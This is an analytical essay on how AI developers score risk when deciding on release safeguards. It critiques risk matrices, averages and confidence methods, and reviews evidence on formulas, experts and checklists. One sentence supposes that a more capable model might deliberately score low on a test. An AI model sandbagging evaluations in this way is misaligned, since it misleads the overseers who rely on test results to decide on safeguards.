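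These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they do. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still do better on average than its alternatives, and that only experiments or historical studies could show this. The evidence they found in favour was weak. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed arguments, and the method's results differed from their assessments by about as much as the students' own assessments differed when they repeated the exercise. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral, but these expectations are little evidence of the method's actual accuracy.

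Few of the inventors explained what to do with the result, either. Without a decision rule, a reader can't tell whether 80% confidence is enough. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should use these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong, direct evidence that the methods work. They also warned that people may accept a number when they would have questioned the same judgement in words.

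The work these methods require is a further obstacle. One of them needs nine probabilities and a table of conditional probabilities for every step of an argument that may have thousands of steps. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates the effort required for Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory and a newer method called Certus. Certus can require the most complex decisions in the worst case, but on average it takes less effort than the other two. That would make it easier to adopt, but it wouldn't make the results more trustworthy.

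### Four rules and one model

The remaining method is to pick the option with the lowest expected loss. At a 4% chance of danger, the expected harm from unrestricted release is 40. Restriction prevents 80% of that harm, or 32, but causes a loss of 20. Since 32 exceeds 20, the developer should restrict the model.

The method assumes that only the average loss matters, and that the developer can assign a probability to the danger and a numerical value to the harm. If either estimate is wrong, the decision may be wrong too.

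| Rule | Calculation for the invented model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15/5 = 3.0, below the cut-off of 3.5 | Do not restrict |
| Risk matrix | 3 × 4 = 12, medium | Do not restrict |
| Gate | Severity 4 and weakness of evidence 4 | Restrict |
| Expected loss | Restriction prevents 32 and costs 20 | Restrict |

All four rules use the same assessment of the same model, but two lead to one decision and two to the other. A developer that sees the scores first can therefore choose a rule that gives the decision it wants. Ziosi and colleagues say the usual order in risk management is to set the criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risk.

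The gate and the expected loss lead to the same decision here for different reasons, and they could easily lead to different ones. If the experts had put the danger at 1%, expected loss would favour unrestricted release, but the gate would still restrict the model because the evidence would be no better. If the 4% came from excellent tests, the gate would allow unrestricted release, but expected loss would still favour restriction.

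Now suppose a conclusive test shows that the model is dangerous. The capability and likelihood scores both rise to 5. But the evidence is now excellent, so the score for its weakness falls from 4 to 1, and the average is (1 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 2)/5 = 3.4. That is still below the cut-off, so the developer would release a model it knows to be dangerous. The gate would also allow release, because the evidence is no longer weak. Only the matrix (5 × 4 = 20, high) and the expected loss (1,000 against 220) would lead to restriction.

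The gate is easy to repair by adding a second one that restricts any model that has shown a high-severity dangerous capability. The average is harder to repair. Weak evidence should raise concern about a reassuring result but lower it about an alarming one, so the strength of the evidence shouldn't be included in the average as a score.

Of the four methods, expected loss works best when the developer can defend a probability estimate, because it is the only one that weighs the harm a restriction prevents against the losses it causes. When nobody can defend an estimate, a pair of gates or a small tree is safer than a sum or a matrix, because neither lets several mild scores offset a large harm. However, gates and trees lead to some unneeded restrictions.

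### What a conclusive test is worth

The evidence grade does not affect the choice between restriction and release when they are compared by expected loss. A 4% estimate based on months of testing and a 4% guess lead to the same choice. The grade matters when the developer can also postpone the choice to gather more evidence.

With no further testing, the developer restricts the model and expects to lose 20 + 0.04 × 200 = 28. With a conclusive test, it would restrict the model only if it turned out to be dangerous. That has a 4% chance and a loss of 220, so the expected loss is

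0.04 × 220 = 8.8.

The test is therefore worth up to $28 million − $8.8 million = $19.2 million. The whole gain comes from the 96% chance that the model is harmless, in which case the developer avoids the $20 million cost of restricting it (0.96 × $20 million = $19.2 million). If the model is dangerous, the developer restricts it with or without the test.

The same test is worth more to a developer that would otherwise have released the model to everyone. It reduces that developer's expected loss from 40 to 8.8, a saving of 31.2, this time by preventing harm.

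A test that misses some dangerous models is worth less. If the developer restricts only the models that fail, each percentage point of misses takes about 0.31 off the 19.2:

| Dangerous models that the test misses | Worth of the test |
|---|---|
| None | 19.2 |
| 10% | 16.1 |
| 30% | 9.8 |
| 60% | 0.5 |

If the test's miss rate were above about 62%, a pass would no longer justify unrestricted release, so the test would be worthless. A second test as weak as the first, which might miss 60%, would therefore hardly be worth paying for, even if the two tests made their mistakes independently.

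As with the published weights, the developer must also subtract any benefits it loses by holding the model back during the test. It could avoid much of that loss by releasing the model only to vetted customers at first and lifting the restriction after a good result. But it would then save only the part of the 20 that it had not lost by that point.

A developer that relies on the average score would see no reason to pay for the test, because neither result would change its plan to release the model without restriction. Even a bad result would bring the average to only 3.4.

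## When do the scores distort the risk they describe?

The invented developer could not use the likelihood score of 3 to decide, because its band of 1% to 10% contains the break-even of 2.5%. Narrowing the band to 1% to 5% would not solve the problem. A model with a 1.1% chance of being dangerous and a model with a 4.9% chance would still get the same score, and if the possible harm were also the same, they would fall in the same cell of the risk matrix.

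| Probability | Expected harm | Harm that restriction prevents | Cost of restriction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 11 | 8.8 | 20 | Release |
| 4.9% | 49 | 39.2 | 20 | Restrict |

A border at exactly 2.5% would be right only for a harm of 1,000. Restriction is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds 25, so the break-even probability is 5% for a harm of 500 and 1.25% for a harm of 2,000. Many of the errors in matrices arise because these break-even points form a curve on a chart of probability against harm, while the borders between a matrix's cells are straight lines.

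### Ties, reversals and results worse than chance

In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Some of the other pairs are ties, because a matrix can give very different risks the same rating. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a scale on which every loss above $20 million gets the top score of 6. A $50 billion loss, about the size of BP's losses from the Macondo oil spill, would get the same score as one just over $20 million.

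Scores can rank two risks in the wrong order, giving the smaller one the higher rating. Unlike a tie, this error can't be seen without the underlying numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of Cox's that uses a matrix from an American military safety standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. A one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first machine is rated medium risk overall, while the second is rated high. But the first machine spills 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second.

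This reversal happens because 840 spills a week and one spill a week fall into the same frequency category. An AI scorecard could have the same fault if assessors rated the severity of each incident separately. A model that helped criminals commit 20,000 frauds of $500 each would cause $10 million of damage, but each fraud would be rated far less severe than a single $1 million break-in. Assessors can avoid this by rating the total harm over a fixed period.

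Better categories cannot remove every reversal, however. Cox worked out which colourings of a matrix are even roughly consistent, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. Take a matrix with three equal bands for likelihood and three for severity, both running from 0 to 1, and let the size of a risk be its likelihood times its severity. Green is the lowest rating, yellow the middle one and red the highest. Cox sets three conditions:

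- **Weak consistency:** every red risk is larger than every green one.
- **Betweenness:** a risk whose likelihood and severity gradually rise cannot go from green to red without passing through yellow.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get the same colour, as far as this is possible for red and green.

The first condition means that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. If it did, the curve of equal risk through the middle of the shared edge would pass through both cells. Because that curve slopes downwards, part of the green cell would lie above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones.

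For a three-by-three matrix, only one colouring meets all three conditions. The cells with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity are green, the cell with the highest of both is red, and the other three are yellow. Even then the sizes of the risks overlap:

| Colour | Smallest risk | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 0.33 |
| Yellow | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Red | 0.44 | 1 |

The colours can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. For example, a risk with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.3 is green, while a risk with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is yellow, even though the first has a size (likelihood times severity) of 0.285 and the second only 0.14. The colours reliably separate only the red risks from the green ones.

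How often reversals occur depends on which combinations of likelihood and severity exist. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when the more severe harms are also the less likely ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his example, which has two bands on each axis. A risk is low if its likelihood and severity are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose that the bands meet at 0.5 and that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75:

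| Likelihood | Severity | Size of the risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low, so the matrix puts any two risks with different ratings in the wrong order. Random guessing would be right half the time. The same happens whenever likelihood and severity add up to between 0.5 and 1. If they add up to more than 1, however, the matrix always puts risks with different ratings in the right order. An inverse relation between likelihood and severity can therefore make the matrix worse than chance, but does not always do so.

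Vatanpour and colleagues expect such inverse relations to be common, because organisations have already worked to make the worst accidents rare. They looked for reversals among 12 infections patients could catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The matrix still rated the larger risks higher, but its low category covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3.

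Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after adding four hypothetical infections that roughly followed the pattern of the real ones. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. They concluded that the problem is real but was limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. Twelve infections are too few to show how common reversals are elsewhere.

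### Rankings that depend on the design

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, whose paper the JPT article summarises, examined 30 oil and gas papers that recommended risk matrices and showed them in use. In 25 of them a higher score meant a worse risk, and in the other five a lower score did. The direction of the scale should make no difference, but it can change the ranking when people multiply scores. Suppose the invented developer compares break-ins with a second danger, that customers will use the model to write scam messages:

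| | Likelihood | Severity | Product if 5 is worst | Product if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 3 | 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Scam messages | 5 | 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

Break-ins come first if 5 is the worst score, because the higher product then marks the larger risk, but scam messages come first if 1 is the worst, because the lower product then marks the larger risk. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a real drilling example in which reversing the scale changed the order of "severe losses" and "blowout prevention". Reversing the scale never changes the ranking if the scores are added instead of multiplied.

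The limits of the bands can also change the result. With the developer's original bands, the invented model's product was 12, or medium. If the developer had instead chosen 0.3% to 3% for a score of 3 and 3% to 30% for a score of 4, the experts' median of 4% would score 4 and the product would be 16, or high. The developer would then restrict the model instead of releasing it. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that small changes in such limits could greatly change a ranking, and there are no established rules for choosing them.

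A one-point difference matters more because assessors use only a small part of the scale. According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, the consultant Douglas Hubbard found that 75% of the answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. Many results therefore depend on the choice between those two scores.

Multiplying scores can also rank risks in the wrong order when each step on a scale stands for the same factor. Suppose each step is five times the previous one, so the scores 1 to 5 stand for 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. A risk with a likelihood score of 5 and a severity score of 1 has a true size of 625 × 1 = 625. A risk with a likelihood score of 2 and a severity score of 3 has a true size of 5 × 25 = 125. Multiplying the scores gives 5 for the larger risk and 6 for the smaller one.

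Replacing the scores with words doesn't help. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* compares two imaginary biological weapons, each scored from 1 to 6 on three properties. Scores of 3 and 4 count as medium, and 5 and 6 as high. The first weapon scores 3, 3 and 6, and the second scores 4 on all three. "Medium, medium, high" sounds worse than "medium, medium, medium", but the product of the scores is 54 for the first weapon and 64 for the second.

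Krisper lists 24 problems and sorts them by the phase of the assessment in which they arise: choosing the factors, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the results, and making the decision. Besides the faults above, the list includes these:

- **Ambiguous categories:** a car safety standard distinguishes situations that most drivers meet a few times a year from those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It is unclear where a situation that arises eight times a year belongs.
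- **Misleading factors:** engineers sometimes multiply the severity of a fault by a score for how hard it is to detect. An easily detected fault can then get a low priority even though it would do just as much damage.
- **Zeros:** if a scale starts at 0 and assessors multiply the scores, a single 0 cancels everything else.
- **Late feedback:** years may pass before anyone learns whether a rating was right, and the people who made it may have left by then.

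In the car standard, lowering one rating can move a component from the strictest safety class to the next strictest, which Krisper says halves the development effort. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to argue for the lower rating. AI developers have a similar reason when a one-step difference in a score determines whether they can release a model without restriction.

Krisper recommends replacing matrices with numerical ranges and simulations, which keep the uncertainty in each estimate. But missing factors and late feedback can also weaken these methods.

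In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) objects that likelihood and severity leave out how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. In a US Army matrix he discusses, "almost certain" serious harm scores 3.8 and "highly likely" catastrophe scores 4.0, and both cells are red. Wall argues that such colours and scores are meaningless unless the decision-maker has chosen them.

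### How people read a matrix

People can misread a matrix even if its ratings are consistent. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested this in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), using two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. Participants saw one or two unnamed flood risks and answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

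In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw the information in one of four forms:

| Form | Average correct answers out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Matrix whose cells grow towards the high end | 7.75 |
| Standard matrix with rectangular cells | 7.60 |
| Short paragraph of text | 7.21 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |

Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, by about half a question. The standard matrix had no clear advantage over the text.

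The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also tested the labels on the scales. Some people saw the numbers 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the previous one. People with the geometric labels answered an average of 10.39 questions correctly, compared with 7.61 for people with the 1-to-5 labels. Most of the advantage remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the geometric labels.

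The labels mattered much more than the grid. With geometric labels and a separate key, people who read text averaged 10.91, compared with 10.32 for those who used the standard matrix and 10.10 for those who used the one with growing cells. People who read text did worse when the researchers put the details from the key into the sentences, perhaps because this made the sentences long and dense. People who used matrices did slightly better when the details were on the axes. The highest average, 11.05, came from combining growing cells, geometric labels and details on the axes. Sutherland and Protopopescu write in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that the British government used this shape of matrix in its 2020 National Risk Register.

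Even with that design, people got about seven of the 18 questions wrong, but most had little experience with matrices, so regular users might do better. A grid may also be more useful for comparing twenty risks than for comparing two. Sutherland and colleagues add that numbers such as 625 can make a rough estimate look more exact than it is. For the invented model, the developer could avoid this by replacing the severity score of 4 with "about $1 billion".

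Most matrices also use colour. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) tested its effects in two randomised studies, in which people chose between ways of reducing risks or stated how much they would pay for a reduction. Sutherland and Protopopescu report that colour biased people towards reductions that changed a risk's colour. The bias was strongest in highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices at work.

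The bias could lead the invented developer to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose one safeguard lowers the chance of a harm of 1,000 from 11% to 9%, which moves the risk from a red cell to a yellow one. Another lowers the chance from 9% to 2%, which leaves the risk in the yellow cell. The first reduces expected harm by 20 and the second by 70, but the first looks like the bigger improvement on the matrix.

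Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out if the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. Colour may still be useful when it marks a required action. The blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation* quotes Proto and colleagues' example of a matrix that shows the severity at which people must act.

### How far raters agree

The international standard for risk assessment techniques, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, warns of "significant variation between raters" who use matrices. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that different assessors gave the same hazard in public leisure activities very different ratings, even after long reflection. Ball and Watt attributed much of the disagreement to people's beliefs and views of the world, which a matrix doesn't record.

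More detailed scoring systems have similar problems. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 users of CVSS, the numerical scoring system for software flaws. The users scored some parts of the system inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them assessed the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave different severity ratings than they had before. Most users knew about CVSS's problems but still found it useful.

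GRADE, the medical method for grading evidence, did better in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013). After two training exercises, 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE working group assessed the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement between two raters.

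| Raters | Overall impression | GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Working group members | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The increase in agreement suggests that a structured method can make ratings more consistent. Some of the increase could come from assessing the same evidence a second time, since everyone used GRADE after forming an impression. The raters also had training and an interest in the method, so the staff of an AI company might agree less. Agreement did not improve further when pairs of raters discussed their grades and settled on one.

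High agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because the raters may share the same mistake. Ten assessors could all give the invented model a capability score of 2 because weak tests missed a dangerous ability. Low agreement is more informative, because if two people give different scores for the same fact, at least one of them must be wrong.

A coarse scale can also hide disagreement. The three experts put the chance that the invented model is dangerous at 1%, 4% and 10%. All three estimates fall in the band from 1% to 10%, so each expert would give the model a likelihood score of 3. The scorecard would show complete agreement, although the first estimate supports release and the other two support restriction.

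A scoring form can influence everyone's answers in the same way. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, healthcare professionals rated the same scenarios on an ordinary matrix and with a method that let them show uncertainty as ranges of likelihood and severity. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for the probabilities. People who agree when using one form might therefore agree on a different answer when using the other.

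### The defence of matrices

Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices as a way to prompt discussion, focus attention and bring some consistency to decisions. He finds them effective for getting quick results in a guided workshop. He also acknowledges their faults. In one of his examples, five risks rated medium have expected losses from $9,000 to $10 million, while a risk rated high has an expected loss of only $90,000.

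Many organisations that gave up their matrix would rely on unaided judgement instead of calculating expected losses. That judgement can have the same faults, and they are harder to see. A manager who calls a model "medium risk" without using a matrix may still treat a 1.1% chance of danger like a 4.9% chance. The manager may also weigh likelihood against severity differently from one week to the next, and nobody else can check how. Because the rules of a matrix are written down, Cox could prove that matrices produce errors.

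A matrix can also add errors that a sensible person would not make. Someone who heard that one machine leaks every 12 minutes and another leaks once a week would probably ask how much each loses in total, but they could fill in the military matrix without knowing. Krisper, citing Hubbard, warns that talking about risks can give people a sense of achievement even if their method hasn't improved the decision. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published studies showing that matrices improve decisions, so defenders of matrices have to rely mostly on arguments and experience.

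The defence is most convincing when people use the matrix to find where they disagree rather than treat the resulting cell as the decision. But this only works if the disagreement is visible. The invented developer's three experts would all choose the same cell and might see nothing to discuss. If each first wrote down a probability, they would notice that one estimate was ten times another and could ask whether they disagreed about the model or the quality of the test.

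### What better design can fix

Several of these faults have simple remedies:

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Multiplying scores ranks a smaller risk higher | Estimate the probability and the harm, and multiply those |
| Frequent small harms look trivial | Rate the total harm over a fixed period |
| Readers misjudge the distance between levels | Use geometric labels or actual amounts |
| A change of colour looks more important than it is | Leave out the colours |
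| Assessors interpret a category differently | Define the event and give each category numerical limits |
| Someone chooses limits to get a particular result | Fix the limits before anyone makes an estimate |

Narrower bands also reduce the largest loss a wrong choice can add. For the invented model, that added loss is the difference between 800*p* and 20. If the developer restricts every model in the band from 1% to 10%, the largest unnecessary loss is 12, at a probability of 1%. If it releases every model in that band, the largest is 60, at 10%. With a band from 2% to 4%, these losses fall to 4 and 12. But placing a model in a narrower band takes better evidence, and when the evidence is poor, the true probability could lie well outside the band.

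No grid can remove ties and reversals completely, because rectangular cells can't follow the curves of equal risk. Pickering's *Risk matrices* also traces reversals to this mismatch. Thomas's *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013) concludes that the problems are inherent in the structure of matrices and recommends other methods of decision analysis. Those methods still depend on a good estimate of the probability.

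A matrix of likelihood and severity also cannot show what a safeguard would achieve. Restricting the invented model is worthwhile at a 4% chance of danger, but not if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model to everyone. The invented model has the same place in the matrix in both situations because its likelihood and severity are the same.

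## Does structured scoring improve decisions?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared two ways of predicting how a person will do. An expert can study the facts and form an overall judgement, or someone can put the same facts into a formula that treats every case alike. These comparisons are the strongest evidence for scoring, although none of them were about AI.

### Formulas against experts

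*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared experts' predictions with those of formulas in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts knew the jobs and organisations. With one possible exception, they had all the information the formulas used, and they often had more. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

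| What they predicted | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Squaring the correlations shows that the formulas accounted for 19% of the variation in job performance and the experts for 8%, so both left most of it unexplained. Even so, Kuncel and colleagues calculate that a company hiring three in ten applicants can lose about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system if people combine the results by judgement.

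The advantage varies by outcome and study. A formula usually does worse on people outside the group used to set its weights, and under the strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. In one study of 38 students, the teachers' ratings did better than the formula (0.74 against 0.54).

Experts lose mainly because they are inconsistent. They give the same fact more weight for one candidate than for the next, and these changes rarely reflect insight. Suppose a committee reviews many models like the invented one, each with a 4% chance of being dangerous. Its estimates are right on average, but half are 2% and half are 6%. It therefore releases the models it rates at 2%, with an expected loss of 40 each, and restricts those it rates at 6%, with an expected loss of 28 each. The average loss is 34, compared with 28 under a rule that restricted every model,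 so inconsistency alone adds 6 per model.

### Equal weights

Calculating a formula's weights normally requires past cases, and a safety team has few. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), found that a lack of past cases matters less than one might expect. He and a colleague compared several methods on five data sets. One method was a "model of the judges", a formula that imitates the weights a judge seems to use but applies them consistently.

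| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judges | Equal weights | Calculated weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | Not given |

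Equal weights did better than the judges every time, and better than the calculated weights in three of the four comparisons. Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, as long as each weight had the correct sign.

This is because sums of the same variables tend to be correlated even when their weights differ. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, say 1, then *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a covariance of 2 + 2 = 4 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 each, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8, even though the weights are reversed. If *X* and *Y* tend to rise together, the correlation is even higher.

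People still have to choose what to measure and then rate it. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors rated several features of tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' ratings of the separate features did.

This is good support for keeping a scorecard's entries separate. It is compatible with the earlier result that an equal-weight average would lead to the invented model's release even after a conclusive test has shown it to be dangerous, because that average violates a condition Dawes states. Each entry must point in the same direction whatever the other entries are. For example, a better school record makes a student more promising whether the test score is high or low. Weak evidence has no fixed direction because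 it undermines both reassuring and alarming results.

### What carries over to rare disasters

Dawes estimates that calculated weights need 15 or 20 past cases per entry before they do better than equal ones. For a scorecard with five entries, that is 75 to 100 models whose true danger is known. No developer has such a collection, and everyone hopes that one will never exist for catastrophic harm. Equal weights need no data to set, but nobody can check the resulting formula without outcomes. When cases are few, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking weights from published research or from the averaged opinions of several experts, but a formula built that way can't be checked without outcomes either.

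The two kinds of decision also differ in what counts as success. Critics told Dawes that a correlation ignores how serious each mistake is. He replied that most such choices are comparative, since a university with a fixed number of places only has to rank its applicants well. A developer has no fixed number of restrictions to assign, so it also has to choose a cut-off. Its formula could rank ten models perfectly by danger, but if the cut-off were too high, the developer could still release one with a 5% chance of being dangerous. For a model like the invented one, that mistake adds an expected loss of 20.

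Another difference is how long a formula stays valid. Kuncel and colleagues respond to the objection that formulas go out of date by arguing that the skills a manager needs have changed little in decades, and that a formula still works after most changes unless the meaning of an entry reverses. This can happen in AI if a more capable model deliberately scores low on a test.

So the lesson about consistency applies here better than the lesson about accuracy. A developer could follow the original studies more closely by predicting an outcome it will soon learn. After a quick first test, it could use a formula to predict the results of a thorough test a month later, and ask its experts for the same prediction. Within a few years it might have enough cases to know whether the formula or the experts predicted better, at least for capability.

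Dawes also describes a decision with no measurable outcome. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted new handgun bullets that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that the proposed bullet would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for a particular bullet. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had the experts rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. On the experts' ratings, the highest-scoring bullet stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and all parties accepted it.

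The weights may have mattered little, since there were only eight bullets to choose from. The useful step was separating what people wanted from what each bullet did. A developer can do the same by having one group estimate the chance that a model is dangerous and another decide how much risk is acceptable, so that neither has a reason to argue about the other's question. The Denver case shows that such a procedure can settle a dispute, though nobody measured whether the new bullet did less harm in use.

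### Structure without a formula

Few executives would let a formula decide whether to release a product. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony offer them a compromise. The group first lists a handful of factors. People then rate each factor on its own evidence, without being influenced by the other factors or their colleagues. The group discusses the decision as a whole only after all the ratings are on display, unless somebody finds a fact that rules the option out. It then makes the final decision by judgement, without giving the factors explicit weights.

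The idea of structured scoring comes from the Israeli army, where Kahneman found in 1956 that interviewers' general impressions of recruits predicted their later success poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, and the simple average of those scores predicted success better. An intuitive judgement made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

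For safeguard decisions, a final judgement has an advantage over an average because people can consider the capability result together with its evidence grade. But there is little evidence for using the method outside hiring. Members of one venture capital firm said it saved time and led to several better investments, but they had chosen the method themselves, and Kahneman and his co-authors say it will take years to quantify the effect.

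Many intelligence agencies recommend the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst draws up a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, marks where the evidence conflicts with a hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from noticing only what supports their first guess. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to use this technique or to work as they liked on a problem with a known correct answer. The analysts who had learned the technique did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

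The technique has a flaw that practice would not remove. It departs from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, when some hypotheses are much more likely than others from the start (Dhami et al., 2019). Suppose 1% of models are dangerous, and 80% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones can solve a certain hacking exercise. Out of 1,000 models, 8 dangerous and 396 harmless ones solve it. A model that solves it therefore has an 8/404, or about 2%, chance of being dangerous, which is below the invented developer's break-even. An analyst who marks the result as evidence against "harmless" would still favour "dangerous", because the table has nowhere to record the original 1%.

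Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that among the same analysts, those who worked without the technique gave slightly more accurate probabilities. The researchers reduced the average error by 61% with a purely statistical correction, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. A developer that already asks several experts for probabilities could do this with almost no extra effort.

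GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework, a template used in medicine, resembles a safeguard scorecard more closely. Before making a recommendation, a guideline panel uses it to consider a treatment's benefits and harms, the quality of the evidence, the resources needed, acceptability and several other points. *The GRADE Evidence-to-Decision Framework* (Neumann et al., 2016) reports feedback from the methods experts who had worked with 15 panels. The experts were mostly positive and felt that the framework gave order to complicated discussions. The study had no comparison panels working without the template, and it did not examine whether patients did better. The intelligence technique, which agencies still teach, would also have received favourable feedback of this kind.

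The data on surgical checklists are much better, because operations are common and their results soon become clear. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items that a surgical team goes through aloud, such as the patient's identity and known allergies. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results in eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced the checklist. Ontario later made its hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison for 101 hospitals there.

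| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals already had fewer deaths, so they had less room to improve, but this can hardly explain why complications stayed the same. The eight hospitals had volunteered and trained their teams. Many hospitals in Ontario had to adopt a checklist quickly, and they reported their own compliance, so some teams may have ticked the boxes without discussing the items.

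Neither study was randomised. Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a trial at two Norwegian hospitals that randomised when each surgical specialty started using the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist can therefore work, and the results probably differ because of how people introduce and use it. A regulator that requires AI developers to complete a scorecard should expect a result closer to Ontario's unless it also checks how they fill it in.

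### No controlled test for AI

No published experiment appears to compare safeguard decisions made with and without a scorecard. Ziosi and colleagues note that even long-established risk analysis methods have been used comparatively little on the most advanced AI systems. AgentStripes and SSVC's decision trees also still need testing, according to their developers. Claims that a scorecard improves safeguard decisions therefore rest on analogy.

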